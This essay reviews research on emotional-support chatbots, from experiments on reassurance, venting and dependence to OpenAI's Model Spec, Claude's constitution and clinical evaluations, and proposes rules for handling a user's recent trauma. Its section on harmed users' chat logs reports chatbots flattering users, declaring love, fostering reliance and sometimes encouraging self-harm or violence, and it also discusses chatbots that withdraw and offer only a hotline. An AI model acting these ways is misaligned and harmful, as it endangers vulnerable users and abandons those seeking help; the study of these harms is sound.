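After a three-minute break, everyone read about a new setback and, without the chatbot, wrote down how they would interpret it and what they would do. The table shows their average negative feelings at each stage, on a scale from 1 to 7.

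| | Help with coping | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.23 | 2.37 |
| After recalling the upsetting event | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| After talking to the chatbot | 3.18 | 3.24 |
| After reading about the new setback | 4.48 | 4.48 |
| After dealing with it alone | 3.49 | 3.77 |

Both conversations brought similar relief. The estimated difference was 0.055 points (p = 0.323; 95% confidence interval about −0.05 to 0.16), so even the largest plausible difference is small. Relief differed only when participants had to manage alone. Negative feelings then fell by 0.99 points in the coping group and 0.71 in the reassurance group, a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.54. Raters who didn't know participants' groups also judged the coping group's written plans slightly better (SMD 0.27).

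People's mood at the end of the chat did not indicate which conversation would help them more a few minutes later. This partly agrees with Nils and Rimé's film experiment, in which listeners helped more by offering a new perspective than by offering sympathy, although there the benefit appeared immediately.

However, the coping group had an advantage in the later task because it involved reinterpreting an event and choosing a step to take, which they had just practised. The result would still be good if they kept the skill, but Wang didn't test them after that session.

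Reassurance also made people more inclined to rely on the chatbot. Their intention to rely on it averaged 3.68 out of 7, compared with 3.05 in the coping group, and they believed more strongly that they would need the AI to feel better next time (4.32 against 3.31). The difference is partly because the chatbot had told them to come back. When Wang removed the questions that most closely echoed the chatbot's words, the gap in intentions shrank by a third. At the end, participants could choose between another AI reply and general written guidance. In the reassurance group 37% chose the AI, against 28% in the coping group, a difference that chance could produce (p = 0.063).

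Ordinary chatbots are probably closer to the coping version. In the study of Reddit posts, for example, GPT-5.6 usually offered a new perspective as well as comfort. An app that sells companionship might be closer to the reassurance version.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether inviting someone to say more is harmful, because both groups had to say what had upset them most. Only the reassuring chatbot encouraged people to keep disclosing, but it also promised to be available and didn't try to change how they saw the event, and any of these differences could explain the results.

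The study also had no group without a chatbot. Negative feelings fell by more than 1.6 points during both conversations, but some of that drop would have happened anyway as the memory faded. After the chat, both groups still felt about 0.9 points worse than before recalling the event. A group that recalled the event and then drafted an email might have done just as well.

Wang excluded severe trauma, bereavement, abuse, self-harm and ongoing crises as topics, and barred people in acute crisis from taking part. These precautions were sensible, but they limit the results to people upset by ordinary disappointments. The woman whose car was hit last night would probably have had to talk about something else.

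### A chatbot or a blank page

In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared talking to a chatbot with writing about the same subject alone. They had 334 people talk to a chatbot and 193 write journal entries. The 12 topics ranged from gratitude to guilt, hurt feelings and depression. For depression, the researchers asked people to describe a time when they had felt very low and what had caused it. Afterwards, participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

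People were happier after talking to the chatbot than after journaling for nine of the 12 topics, and the difference was largest for the unpleasant ones. The difference grew by about 1.4 points with each step from the happiest topic to the unhappiest, or roughly 16 points over the whole list. If being questioned about a painful experience usually left people feeling terrible, that should have shown up in the results for the unpleasant topics.

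Part of the explanation may be the chatbot's tone. A separate AI model scored each message from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The chatbot tended to match the participants' tone but was more positive than they were in 90% of cases, and on unpleasant topics their own messages became more positive as the conversation went on. Heffner and colleagues turned this into a simple model:

happiness after the chat ≈ sum of [weight × (tone of message − expected tone)]

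The expected tone of a person's first message is neutral, or 5, and the expected tone of later messages is that of the first. Someone who starts at 2 and ends at 6 is therefore 3 points below expectation at the start and 4 points above it at the end. The estimated weight was 2.20 for the first message and 0.97 for the last, so how people started mattered most, but those who became more positive also ended up happier. The same model predicted happiness after journaling reasonably well (a correlation of 0.47) from the tone of people's writing alone.

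This doesn't show that the chatbot's cheerfulness caused the improvement. A person who is starting to feel better for any reason will both write more cheerfully and report being happier.

The comparison with journaling was also uneven. Each chatbot conversation lasted about five minutes, while each journal entry took about one minute and averaged 12 words, far shorter than a typical expressive writing session. The journaling group rated their happiness almost immediately after thinking about something painful, whereas the chatbot group had several more minutes to recover. Because nobody rated their happiness beforehand, the study can't show that anyone ended up happier than they started.

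Before the chatbot replied, people in the chatbot group wrote first messages of about the same length and tone as the journal entries. The difference in happiness therefore probably came from something after the first message, whether the chatbot's replies or just the extra time.

In *AI as your ally*, Hu, Chua and colleagues (2025) had 150 participants vent once to a chatbot and once in writing, a week apart and in varying order. According to SMU, the researchers' university in Singapore, participants recalled a frustrating experience with another person, then either talked about it for 10 minutes with a chatbot called My AI or typed their thoughts into a document. They felt less angry, frustrated and afraid after using the chatbot than after writing. Their sadness and stress did not differ significantly, and they did not feel significantly more supported or less lonely after using the chatbot.

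Hu and colleagues compared two ways of venting and had no group that didn't vent, so the chatbot may have calmed people down, or typing alone may have kept them angry. Their result is therefore compatible with Bushman's punching-bag experiment, in which venting made people angrier.

A follow-up experiment suggests that people don't need to believe a human is listening to feel better after venting. Hu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional support through AI*, had 279 people vent either to an AI or to what they thought was a person. An AI wrote the replies in both groups, with slight edits to make the "human" ones convincing. Stress and loneliness fell and perceived support rose by similar amounts in the two groups. But because everyone vented and got a reply, the experiment can't separate the effect of the conversation from people calming down on their own.

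The one experiment that slightly favoured journaling ran for longer. Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, asked 52 students in Singapore to chat with ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes every evening for five days, and to keep a journal for another five. Half the students chatted first, and all of them could talk or write about anything. Their average self-esteem was 2.63 on a four-point scale after chatting and 2.72 after journaling (p = 0.045).

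Ho and colleagues write that self-esteem fell after the chats and rose after journaling. Their data can't show either change, because they took no measurements before the experiment. Journaling may have raised self-esteem while chatting did nothing, or chatting may have lowered it while journaling did nothing.

The difference in self-esteem may be due to chance. Self-esteem was one of ten measures of well-being, and none of the other nine, which included loneliness, anxiety and stress, differed significantly. If the ten measures were independent, at least one would produce a p-value of 0.045 or lower by chance about 37% of the time. The researchers' Bayesian analysis found the data about equally likely with or without a difference (a ratio of 1.06). The study is therefore very weak evidence of harm, but 52 people are too few to rule out modest effects on the other measures.

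### Whom people turn to next

The debriefing trials barely tested whether a session displaces support from family and friends. Researchers studying chatbots have come closer to testing this by asking people whom they would rather confide in next time.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report two experiments in which people recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month, good or bad. Participants said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger, and the researchers then assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their choice. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the human was another participant. The researchers told the AI and the human to be supportive and empathetic in the five-minute conversations. The analysis covered 944 people who had shared an experience.

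People who had wanted an AI and got one rated the conversation as more empathetic and enjoyable than people who talked to a stranger did. Those who had wanted a human but got an AI mostly rated it no better than a conversation with a stranger. An AI model scored the chatbot's replies as equally empathetic in both cases, so the difference lay in how people received them. The woman who asked for an email hadn't chosen to confide in anyone, so sympathy may do less for her than for people who seek it.

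After the conversation, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a stranger. Shi and colleagues conclude that using AI for support makes people more likely to choose it again. The figures for their initial choices suggest a different emphasis:

| | Chose AI before the conversation | Would choose AI next time |
|---|---|---|
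| Talked to an AI | 68% | 70% |
| Talked to a stranger | 62% | 46% |

Talking to the AI hardly changed the overall share of people who preferred it. Most of the gap arose because people who had talked to a stranger became more willing to do so again, perhaps because the stranger was less judgmental than they had feared. On this evidence, five minutes with a chatbot doesn't put many people off human company, but it may replace a conversation that would have made human company more appealing.

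The assignment wasn't perfectly random. People who couldn't be paired with a stranger within three minutes went to the AI instead, and technical problems and short conversations removed more people from the human group. The experiments also compared the AI only with strangers, whereas the woman in the crash has a sister. They measured ratings and preferences, which don't show whether anyone was better off.

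The same paper reports a longer trial, run with OpenAI, in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI, a human or both about personal issues.

| Topic of the daily chats | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
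|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

This is better evidence that confiding in a chatbot can shift people away from other people. All participants used ChatGPT every day, so familiarity with it can't explain why the preference changed only in the groups that were free to discuss personal matters. The groups differed somewhat at the start, but the analysis adjusted for people's initial preference for AI. Compared with the impersonal group, the share choosing a human fell significantly more in the personal group, but not in the group that could discuss anything.

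Still, after a month of these chats, nearly three-quarters of the personal group would choose a human. The study didn't record whether they called their friends any less. The analysis covered only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly because the others had missed daily tasks or surveys. Those who kept going may have been the ones who liked the conversations.

Shi and colleagues then analysed the content of the conversations. People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer AI at the end (an odds ratio of 1.98 for each standard deviation), and so were people who shared more problems (1.91). The chatbot's personal questions were also associated with this shift, but there was no such association for a separate measure of how often it enquired about personal information. The researchers hadn't randomised any of this behaviour. Someone who is unhappy,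 or who already enjoys talking to the chatbot, will share more problems and so receive more validation.

### Chatbots built to treat people

Purpose-built mental health chatbots have a longer record than general ones like ChatGPT, and their results are mostly good. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 randomised trials in adolescents and young adults (aged 15 to 39). A negative standardised mean difference (SMD) means that chatbot users were better off.

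| Outcome | SMD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mental distress | −0.35 | −0.46 to −0.24 |
| Depression | −0.43 | −0.62 to −0.23 |
| Anxiety | −0.37 | −0.58 to −0.17 |
| Negative feelings | −0.27 | −0.53 to −0.01 |
| Positive feelings | 0.03 | −0.15 to 0.21 |

(For positive feelings, a higher score is better, so the last row shows no clear benefit.)

These averages make it unlikely that such programmes worsen distress in general, but the programmes have little in common with an open-ended conversation about a crash. Of the 31 trials, 18 used chatbots that followed fixed rules, 10 used chatbots that picked their replies from a stored set, and only 3 used chatbots that composed their own. Most of the programmes taught cognitive behavioural therapy, so they were closer to the single-session skills programmes that have replaced debriefing than to debriefing.

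The three trials of generative chatbots leave a lot of uncertainty. Their combined effect on depression was potentially large but not statistically significant. One of the three accounted for nearly all the variation between the 11 results on negative feelings, though the average remained significant when it was excluded.

The benefit for overall distress was clear when chatbots were compared with waiting lists or information such as e-books, but not when they were compared with active treatments. Some of the benefit may therefore come from expecting to improve and having something to do every day. In 17 of the trials, more than a fifth of the chatbot group dropped out. If people left because the chatbot was upsetting them, the results from those who stayed would make it look safer than it was.

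Fifteen trials followed people up for two weeks to six months, much longer than most of the experiments above. But Feng and colleagues based their averages on scores from the end of each programme, so the averages don't show whether the benefits lasted.

A generative chatbot has also shown promise with patients. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial of US adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders in which a therapy chatbot, Therabot, reduced symptoms significantly compared with a waiting list, a difference that natural recovery can't explain. But like the participants in exposure therapy, these people had a recognised problem and had signed up for help with it. Their improvement doesn't establish that a general chatbot should start similar conversations with people who want help with something else, such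 as an email.

### Unhappy users or harmful chatbots

Outside experiments, people who confide in chatbots a great deal are often unhappy. The difficulty is working out which came first.

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI. It measured well-being with six questions, on topics such as loneliness and life satisfaction, and asked how willing people were to share personal thoughts and feelings with chatbots. The roughly 12% (about 130 people) who said they used the app mainly for companionship had lower well-being than the rest, although people who used chatbots more intensively tended to have higher well-being.

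Among people who wanted companionship from the app, those who disclosed more had lower well-being (a coefficient of about −0.30), while among people who used it for other reasons, more disclosure went with very slightly higher well-being (0.08).

That apparently worrying result depends on how the researchers decided who was using the app for companionship. They also classified people by how they described their relationship with their favourite chatbot, which put 51% of them in the companionship group. The link between disclosure and lower well-being was then weaker and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.185 for the difference between groups).

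Distress could easily cause the disclosure. In the chats that 237 users donated, the conversations with the most personal disclosure were often about emotional distress (61%) or suicidal thoughts (18%). People have usually been distressed for some time before they tell a chatbot that they want to die. Users with fewer friends and relatives to confide in also disclosed more to chatbots, and having few confidants is itself linked to lower well-being.

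Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that lower well-being may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, and that a survey taken at one time can't show which causes the other. Stanford HAI's article publicizing the study, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), was less careful, reporting that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse". The researchers can't know this because they never measured how anyone felt before opening up.

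The study also found little evidence that chatbots make up for a lack of friends. Users with small social networks had lower well-being whether or not they used the app for companionship. This is again a comparison between different people, so those who turned to a chatbot may have been lonelier to begin with, and might have been even worse off without it.

The most alarming evidence comes from 19 people who say a chatbot harmed them. Moore and colleagues collected their chat logs, which contain 391,562 messages. Many of these people came from a support group, and some had appeared in news reports. The researchers included only logs that showed signs of delusional thinking. One user came to believe that the AI was sentient and died by suicide while messaging it.

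When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots often acknowledged their feelings, but in a small number of cases they encouraged self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts about a third of the time. The replies that encouraged self-harm or violence are indefensible, but it is much harder to tell what part the chatbots played in users' delusions. Some users may have been becoming ill before the conversations started, and illness may be why they talked to a chatbot for so long.

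More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of flattery or excessive agreement, but the study included no logs from unharmed people for comparison. Notsu's study found sympathy, which isn't the same as flattery, in almost all ordinary first replies, so a high figure alone doesn't identify what went wrong. Conversations tended to continue for longer after declarations of love or friendship. These declarations may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have been more likely to exchange them.

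Other collections of reported harms have the same limits. Moore and colleagues describe a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed, and a list of 21 possible psychological harms drawn from a survey and expert workshops. One of these, triggering past negative experiences, resembles the harm that debriefing may have done. The list shows that people are concerned about this harm, but not how often it happens or whether those affected would have recovered faster without the chatbot.

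These reports are of little use for judging whether an ordinary invitation to say more can cause harm. The people in the chat logs had become absorbed in beliefs about sentient machines, religious missions or great discoveries, often over thousands of messages. Someone who slept badly for a year after answering a chatbot's two questions about a crash would probably blame the crash, and so would never join a support group for people harmed by AI.

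### What the experiments have left out

The table lists the main experiments with general chatbots, with the comparison each one made.

| Experiment | What people discussed | Compared with | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | A recent everyday upset | The same chatbot with a different style | Same session |
| Heffner and colleagues | Set topics, pleasant and unpleasant | Short journal entries | Straight after each topic |
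| Hu and colleagues (2025) | A frustrating experience with someone | Typing alone | Straight after each session |
| Ho and colleagues | Anything | Five days of journaling | End of each five days |
| Shi and colleagues, two experiments | A significant experience, good or bad | A human stranger | Straight after |
| Shi and colleagues, daily chats | Personal, impersonal or any topics | Other topics with the same chatbot | 28 days |

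None of these experiments specifically recruited people who had recently been through a trauma. A few participants may have chosen to discuss one, but too few to reveal an effect on them. This matters because the signs of harm from debriefing were strongest in people who were very distressed or on edge soon after the event. The trials Feng and colleagues reviewed included some help for women who had experienced partner violence, but they compared whole chatbot programmes with no chatbot, so they can't show the effect of any one kind of reply.

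The experiments also didn't compare a chatbot that asks for more with the same chatbot when it doesn't. In most of them, the researchers had already asked people to describe something emotional before the chatbot replied. Participants therefore came prepared to talk, unlike the woman in the crash, and any harm from being asked by the researchers would have affected both groups. An experiment on her situation would let people mention a painful event in passing while asking for practical help, and randomise whether the chatbot asked more about it.

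The timing is just as important, because debriefing's possible harm was mainly a failure to recover, which takes months to appear. Even the 28-day trial would have ended before most of the natural recovery from a trauma happened, and it tracked whom people wanted to talk to rather than whether they still had nightmares.

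## What companies' behaviour specifications say, and what the evidence would change, 2024 to 2026

No trial has tested whether a chatbot should ask a user about a crash that happened the night before, but its developer still has to decide how it should reply. Some companies publish such decisions in a behaviour specification, a document that describes how their AI models should behave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude.

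Behaviour specifications describe how a company wants its models to behave, which may differ from what users get. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target, usually set up to three months ahead of how the company's current models behave. The wording still matters because OpenAI trains its models towards the Spec and checks them against it.

### How OpenAI's wording changed

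In the first draft of the Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI (2024) told its models to give people who raised mental health topics a space to "feel heard and understood". It also told them to encourage these users to seek support, to mention crisis services where relevant, and not to change the subject, end the conversation or pretend to know what the user was going through. OpenAI did not tell models in this passage to encourage users to disclose more.

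Before September 2025, OpenAI replaced the passage with a longer one that comes closer to elicitation. The model should help the user feel heard and "explore what they are experiencing", rather than concentrate on "fixing" the problem. It should also avoid judgement, diagnoses and unrealistic reassurance. The word "explore" could cover very different questions. A chatbot might ask the woman what worries her about the drive to work, or what she saw just before the other car hit her.

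The advice not to focus on fixing things also fits poorly with the experiments. In Nils and Rimé's film study, people recovered better when the listener offered a new perspective, and in Wang's, they coped better on their own after a chatbot had helped them plan a next step. OpenAI may have been trying to stop the model from answering grief with a list of tips. In a survey by Sentio, an organisation that trains therapists, users complained of "cookie cutter" replies that told them to eat well, exercise and go outside. A better instruction would rule out generic advice without discouraging practical help.

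In October 2025, OpenAI similarly described ChatGPT in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* as "a supportive space for people to process what they're feeling" that could also guide them towards friends, family or a professional. "Process" probably has its everyday meaning here, but debriefing also offered people a supportive space to process what had happened, and it didn't prevent PTSD.

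### Delusions, dependence and teenagers

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* kept the passage about exploring and added protections against two other dangers. The first is that a chatbot might encourage delusions or mania. Under the spec, models should accept what a user feels without affirming or escalating an "ungrounded belief" that might cause distress. In one example, a user thinks that newscasters can read their thoughts, and the recommended reply asks about times when the newscasters said nothing related to those thoughts.

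The second danger is dependence, so a model must not build a relationship that weakens the user's ability or desire to have relationships with people. In another example, a user talks of giving up on their friends. In the recommended reply, the model asks whether the user has told the friends how they feel. In the reply OpenAI rejects, the model agrees that people let you down and suggests relying on the chatbot instead.

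Both additions would improve the invented conversation in which the woman ends up saying that she ruins everything. The chatbot shouldn't accept that judgement, and it might suggest that she ring her sister. But neither addition rules out asking her what was going through her mind before the impact.

OpenAI also gave these protections more authority than the mental health passage. They are "root" rules, which neither users nor the developers who build apps on OpenAI's models can override. The mental health passage is a default that either can change with an explicit instruction. A user can therefore tell the chatbot to stop asking about the crash. The developer of a companion app could likewise tell the chatbot to question users closely about their past, as long as it followed the root rules.

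Some of the examples in the October 2025 version are relevant to elicitation, although OpenAI wrote them for other purposes. In one, a user says they feel a little lonely tonight, and the recommended reply offers to listen or to chat about something else, then asks which would help more. OpenAI included it to show warmth without false intimacy, but it also shows how to leave the choice to the user. In another, a user wonders whether to end a relationship, and the recommended reply suggests thinking back to when their feelings began to change and asks what was different then. That is reasonable for someone who wants advice about a partner, but a model that learned to respond the same way to someone who had been in a crash would be asking them to relive the worst moment.

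In OpenAI's example of a user who says they might kill themselves, the recommended reply offers sympathy and crisis numbers but asks nothing, not even whether the person is in danger now. Research on asking about suicide gives good support for a direct question here. The example therefore omits the question with the best evidence behind it, while the instruction to "explore" sets no limit on questions with much weaker support.

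In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: put safety first, encourage support from people offline, treat teenagers as teenagers, and be transparent. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, models should involve parents or other trusted adults when there is a credible risk, and make clear that AI can't replace real-world care. Under an August 2026 update, described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should also not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

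The company's summaries of these two updates mention no limit on questioning teenagers about painful experiences, although most of the research on co-rumination concerns teenagers. ChatGPT could ask a girl one sympathetic question after another about the same falling-out every evening, without ever flirting with her or claiming to have feelings. OpenAI's reminders to take a break during long sessions might help a little.

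### The October 2026 version

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to people's circumstances and following relevant social and professional norms. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

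These values could support either reply to the woman. Clinical guidelines advise against debriefing, so a model that follows professional norms might avoid asking her to recount the crash. But therapists also ask open questions about feelings, and a model might do the same. Faithfulness to her intent gives a clearer answer, since she asked for an email.

The new version also has guidance on how a model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what the user wants. A chatbot that remembers the crash could suggest a route that avoids the junction, without asking the woman how she feels about driving.

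The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The woman's email would make a better example than most, because offering sympathy, providing the draft and asking about the crash all look kind, but only the question about the crash might do harm.

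OpenAI's examples are also too short to show a model when to stop asking questions. OpenAI does not intend them to simulate a full conversation, and a single question about a crash will usually look harmless. If questioning does harm, the harm more likely comes from the fifth or sixth question, so OpenAI would need at least one longer example.

### Anthropic's preference for judgement

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) generally favours giving Claude good values and judgement over strict rules. It says Claude should consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. In its example, a user says their boss will fire them if they don't fix some code, and Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it.

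This closely resembles the case of the woman and her email. It leaves the decision to Claude, which could offer a kind word and fix the code, or ask how long things have been bad at work. Another passage favours the first option, because it states that Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", and turning a request for an email into a conversation about a car crash seems too liberal.

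Askell and colleagues are wary of rules in emotional conversations because they think training a model on one narrow behaviour can change its character more broadly. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help, even when this didn't serve the user, it might come to see itself as something that protects itself first. A ban on asking about painful experiences could similarly make a chatbot cold to anyone who mentions one. They present this view of training as their current understanding and don't describe an experiment that supports it, but it is a good reason to explain any new rule to the model and to allow exceptions.

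They also accept that rules work better when mistakes would have severe consequences or when judgement may not be reliable enough. Judgement about whether to ask the woman for more detail is probably unreliable, because the model and the people who rate its replies usually have no information about how a question affected the person. A default with stated reasons, which Claude could depart from, would suit this problem better than a ban or unguided judgement.

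### The harm of backing away

A chatbot can also hurt people by refusing to listen. OpenAI has recognised this since the 2024 draft, which gave three examples of bad replies to someone who says they might kill themselves. In the first, the chatbot says it isn't a therapist and gives a hotline number. In the second, it insists on being positive, and in the third, it says it isn't comfortable with the subject and suggests a different one.

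Judd and colleagues warn that a chatbot that withdraws may also discourage people from seeking help elsewhere. Someone who tells a chatbot about an assault may be telling the story for the first time, and if it responds only with a phone number, they may decide not to try again. But the study used fictional clients, so it can't show how often this happens. The evidence that withdrawing harms people is therefore no more direct than the evidence that questioning harms them.

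A ban on detailed accounts would also interfere with treatment. Suppose a patient in written exposure therapy wants to talk to a chatbot about the account she has just written. If the chatbot keeps interrupting to comfort her or suggest a breathing exercise, it encourages the avoidance that her therapist is trying to reduce. So a sensible rule would limit what the chatbot asks for without limiting what the user may tell it.

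Taken literally, OpenAI's instruction that a model should "never change or quit the conversation" goes too far, because it would forbid a chatbot from suggesting a break to someone who has spent two hours on the same worry. OpenAI can't mean that, since its example reply to the lonely user offers to talk about something else. The user can decline such an offer, whereas in all the bad examples the chatbot ends or diverts the conversation on its own initiative.

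Professional advice has mostly concerned whether people should rely on chatbots at all. When the American Psychological Association issued a health advisory in November 2025, its chief executive, Arthur Evans, said that chatbots' ability to guide someone safely through a crisis was "limited and unpredictable". In a statement for OpenAI's announcement about teenagers, Evans also asked for young people's use of AI to be supervised and discussed with trusted adults. That is sensible advice for parents, but it doesn't help developers decide what a chatbot should say next.

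Trauma-informed care comes closer. Staff in health and social services who practise it assume that anyone they meet may have been through a trauma, and try to give people safety, choice and control. A chatbot that followed this approach would let users decide how much to tell, explain why a question is necessary, and accept "I'd rather not say" without asking again. These courtesies are reasonable even if they don't affect recovery, and the trials of debriefing and expressive writing didn't isolate their effect.

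### Six rules the evidence would support

The following rules are written as defaults, so a user who wants something else can ask for it.

1. Do what the user asked before discussing the painful event. The film-clip experiment on distraction and the writing trial with separated adults both point this way, but neither involved a chatbot or a recent trauma, so this is weak support. But the rule costs very little, because the user gets the email and can still talk afterwards.

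2. Let the user decide how much to describe, and don't ask for the sights, sounds, thoughts or worst moments of a recent event. "Recent" could mean the past month, which is the period that the Cochrane review of debriefing covered. The evidence that such questions do harm is weak, since it comes mainly from small subgroups in the Oxford and Amsterdam trials. The evidence that a single session of recounting brings no lasting benefit is better. Psychological first aid already includes a similar rule for human helpers. There has to be an exception for tasks that need detail. If the woman wants help with an insurance claim, the chatbot should ask where and when the crash happened and what the damage was, but it doesn't need to ask how she felt.

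3. Ask directly about danger. A chatbot should ask whether someone is injured, whether they are safe where they are and, if they sound suicidal, whether they are thinking of killing themselves. This rule has the strongest support of the six, from the research on asking about suicide, although those studies used human interviewers or questionnaires and not chatbots.

4. When someone seems to want to talk, ask whether they would like the chatbot to listen or to help with the problem. The experiments by Shi and colleagues, in which choosing the AI made its support more welcome, are only indirect evidence for this, because participants chose between an AI and a person, not between two kinds of help. The main argument for the rule is that the chatbot otherwise has to guess.

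5. Follow sympathy with something the person can use, such as information about common reactions, another way of seeing what happened, or a next step. The support for this is moderate, because the experiments by Nils and Rimé and by Wang lasted two days at most and dealt with upsetting films or everyday setbacks. In the first days after a trauma, information is probably the safest of the three, because the educational debriefing in Amsterdam showed no sign of harm. One person in the Sentio survey particularly valued an explanation of what a panic attack was doing to their body.

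6. Notice when the conversation is going round in circles, and make it easy to stop. If a user has made the same point several times and feels no better, the chatbot could gently mention this and suggest a person to call or something else to do. It shouldn't end every reply with another question, or revive the subject weeks later unless the user has agreed to a check-in. The laboratory experiments on rumination measured only short-term effects and the research on co-rumination is mostly correlational, so the case for this rule is plausible but weak.

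These rules would change OpenAI's text less than one might expect from how many there are. The company could replace "explore what they are experiencing" with an instruction to follow the user's lead on detail, and remove the contrast with fixing the problem. It could also add a direct question to its example of a suicidal user. Anthropic could keep its general approach and explain the same points as considerations for Claude to weigh.

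### Two replies to the same message

Suppose the woman writes, "Can you email my manager, Sam, to say I'll be late? Another driver hit my car last night."

A weak reply would be: "I'm so sorry. That must have been terrifying, and it can shake your whole sense of safety. What do you remember most about the moment it happened? We can get to the email whenever you're ready."

This sounds caring, but it assumes she has a fear she hasn't mentioned and asks for the most upsetting part of the memory. It also makes her wait for the email, so she may feel she has to answer first.

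A better reply would be: "I'm sorry about the crash. Are you hurt? If you hit your head or any pain is getting worse, it's best to get checked today. Here's a draft: 'Hi Sam, another driver hit my car last night, so I'll be late this morning. I'll let you know when I expect to arrive.' I can also help with the insurance, or you can tell me about the crash if you'd like."

The only question in this reply is about her safety. The last sentence invites her to say more, but this is one of several offers, and she can ignore it without losing anything.

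If she answers that she isn't hurt but keeps seeing the headlights, she has chosen to bring up the memory, and going straight back to the email would be unkind. The chatbot could say that this sounds horrible, that many people replay a crash for a while, and that this usually fades. It could then ask whether she wants to talk about it or plan how to get to work without driving. If she wants to talk, it should listen, and it doesn't need to ask what else she saw.

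### Would an offer be enough?

The strongest objection to these rules is that some people need to be asked. Someone who feels ashamed of what happened may take a general offer as politeness and say nothing, whereas a specific question would show them that they can talk about it. Many people do value the chance to talk, as the debriefed women in the miscarriage trial seemed to, although they were no less distressed than the other women four months later.

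Whether an offer is better than a question depends on figures that nobody has. Suppose that 1,000 people mention a recent trauma in passing. If the chatbot asks each of them for details, this sets back the recovery of 10 people and helps 30 who would otherwise have told nobody, a net benefit to 20. If it makes an offer instead, perhaps it sets back only two and helps 25, which is slightly better, at 23. But if shame keeps more people silent and the offer helps only 15, the net benefit falls to 13 and the direct question would have been the better choice. (This counts a setback and a benefit as equally important, which they may not be.)

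An offer may keep most of the benefit of a question while avoiding some of the risk, though most people would probably be fine either way. The case for an offer is stronger when the user was in a crash the night before, since most people are about to improve anyway, than when the user was assaulted ten years ago and has never told anyone. With the older event, there is less natural recovery to disturb, and a gentle question may be worth more.

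A chatbot can also repeat an offer too often. In March 2026, OpenAI updated one of its models to use fewer "teaser-style" phrases, including ones that begin "If you want…". A chatbot that ended every message to the woman with another offer to discuss the crash would press her almost as much as one that kept asking about it. One offer is enough, because she will know that she can come back to it.

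## Testing models for this kind of harm, 2025 and 2026

A company that adopted rules like these would need to check whether its models followed them. Companies do this with evaluations, which are repeatable tests of how a model behaves or how its behaviour affects people. Nearly all published evaluations of emotional conversations test only the model's behaviour. They could show that a chatbot asked the woman about her crash, but not whether she slept worse afterwards.

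### What the companies test

When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, it reported results for three kinds of conversation: those with signs of psychosis, mania or other severe symptoms; those about suicide or self-harm; and those in which the user seemed unhealthily attached to the chatbot. The company wrote a guide to good and bad replies for each kind, and an automated grader checked the model against the guide on more than 1,000 difficult conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared the model's replies with those of an older model, GPT-4o.

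| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that followed the guide, previous version | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Replies that followed the guide, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in bad replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Weekly users who show such signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |

OpenAI chose conversations that its models were likely to get wrong, so these scores don't describe everyday use. The shares of users are small but amount to many people. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, and 0.15% of that is about 1.2 million people a week.

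The woman in the crash isn't psychotic, suicidal or attached to the chatbot, so a bad reply to her wouldn't lower any of these scores.

Even for the conversations OpenAI did test, the clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If half the replies were desirable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time.

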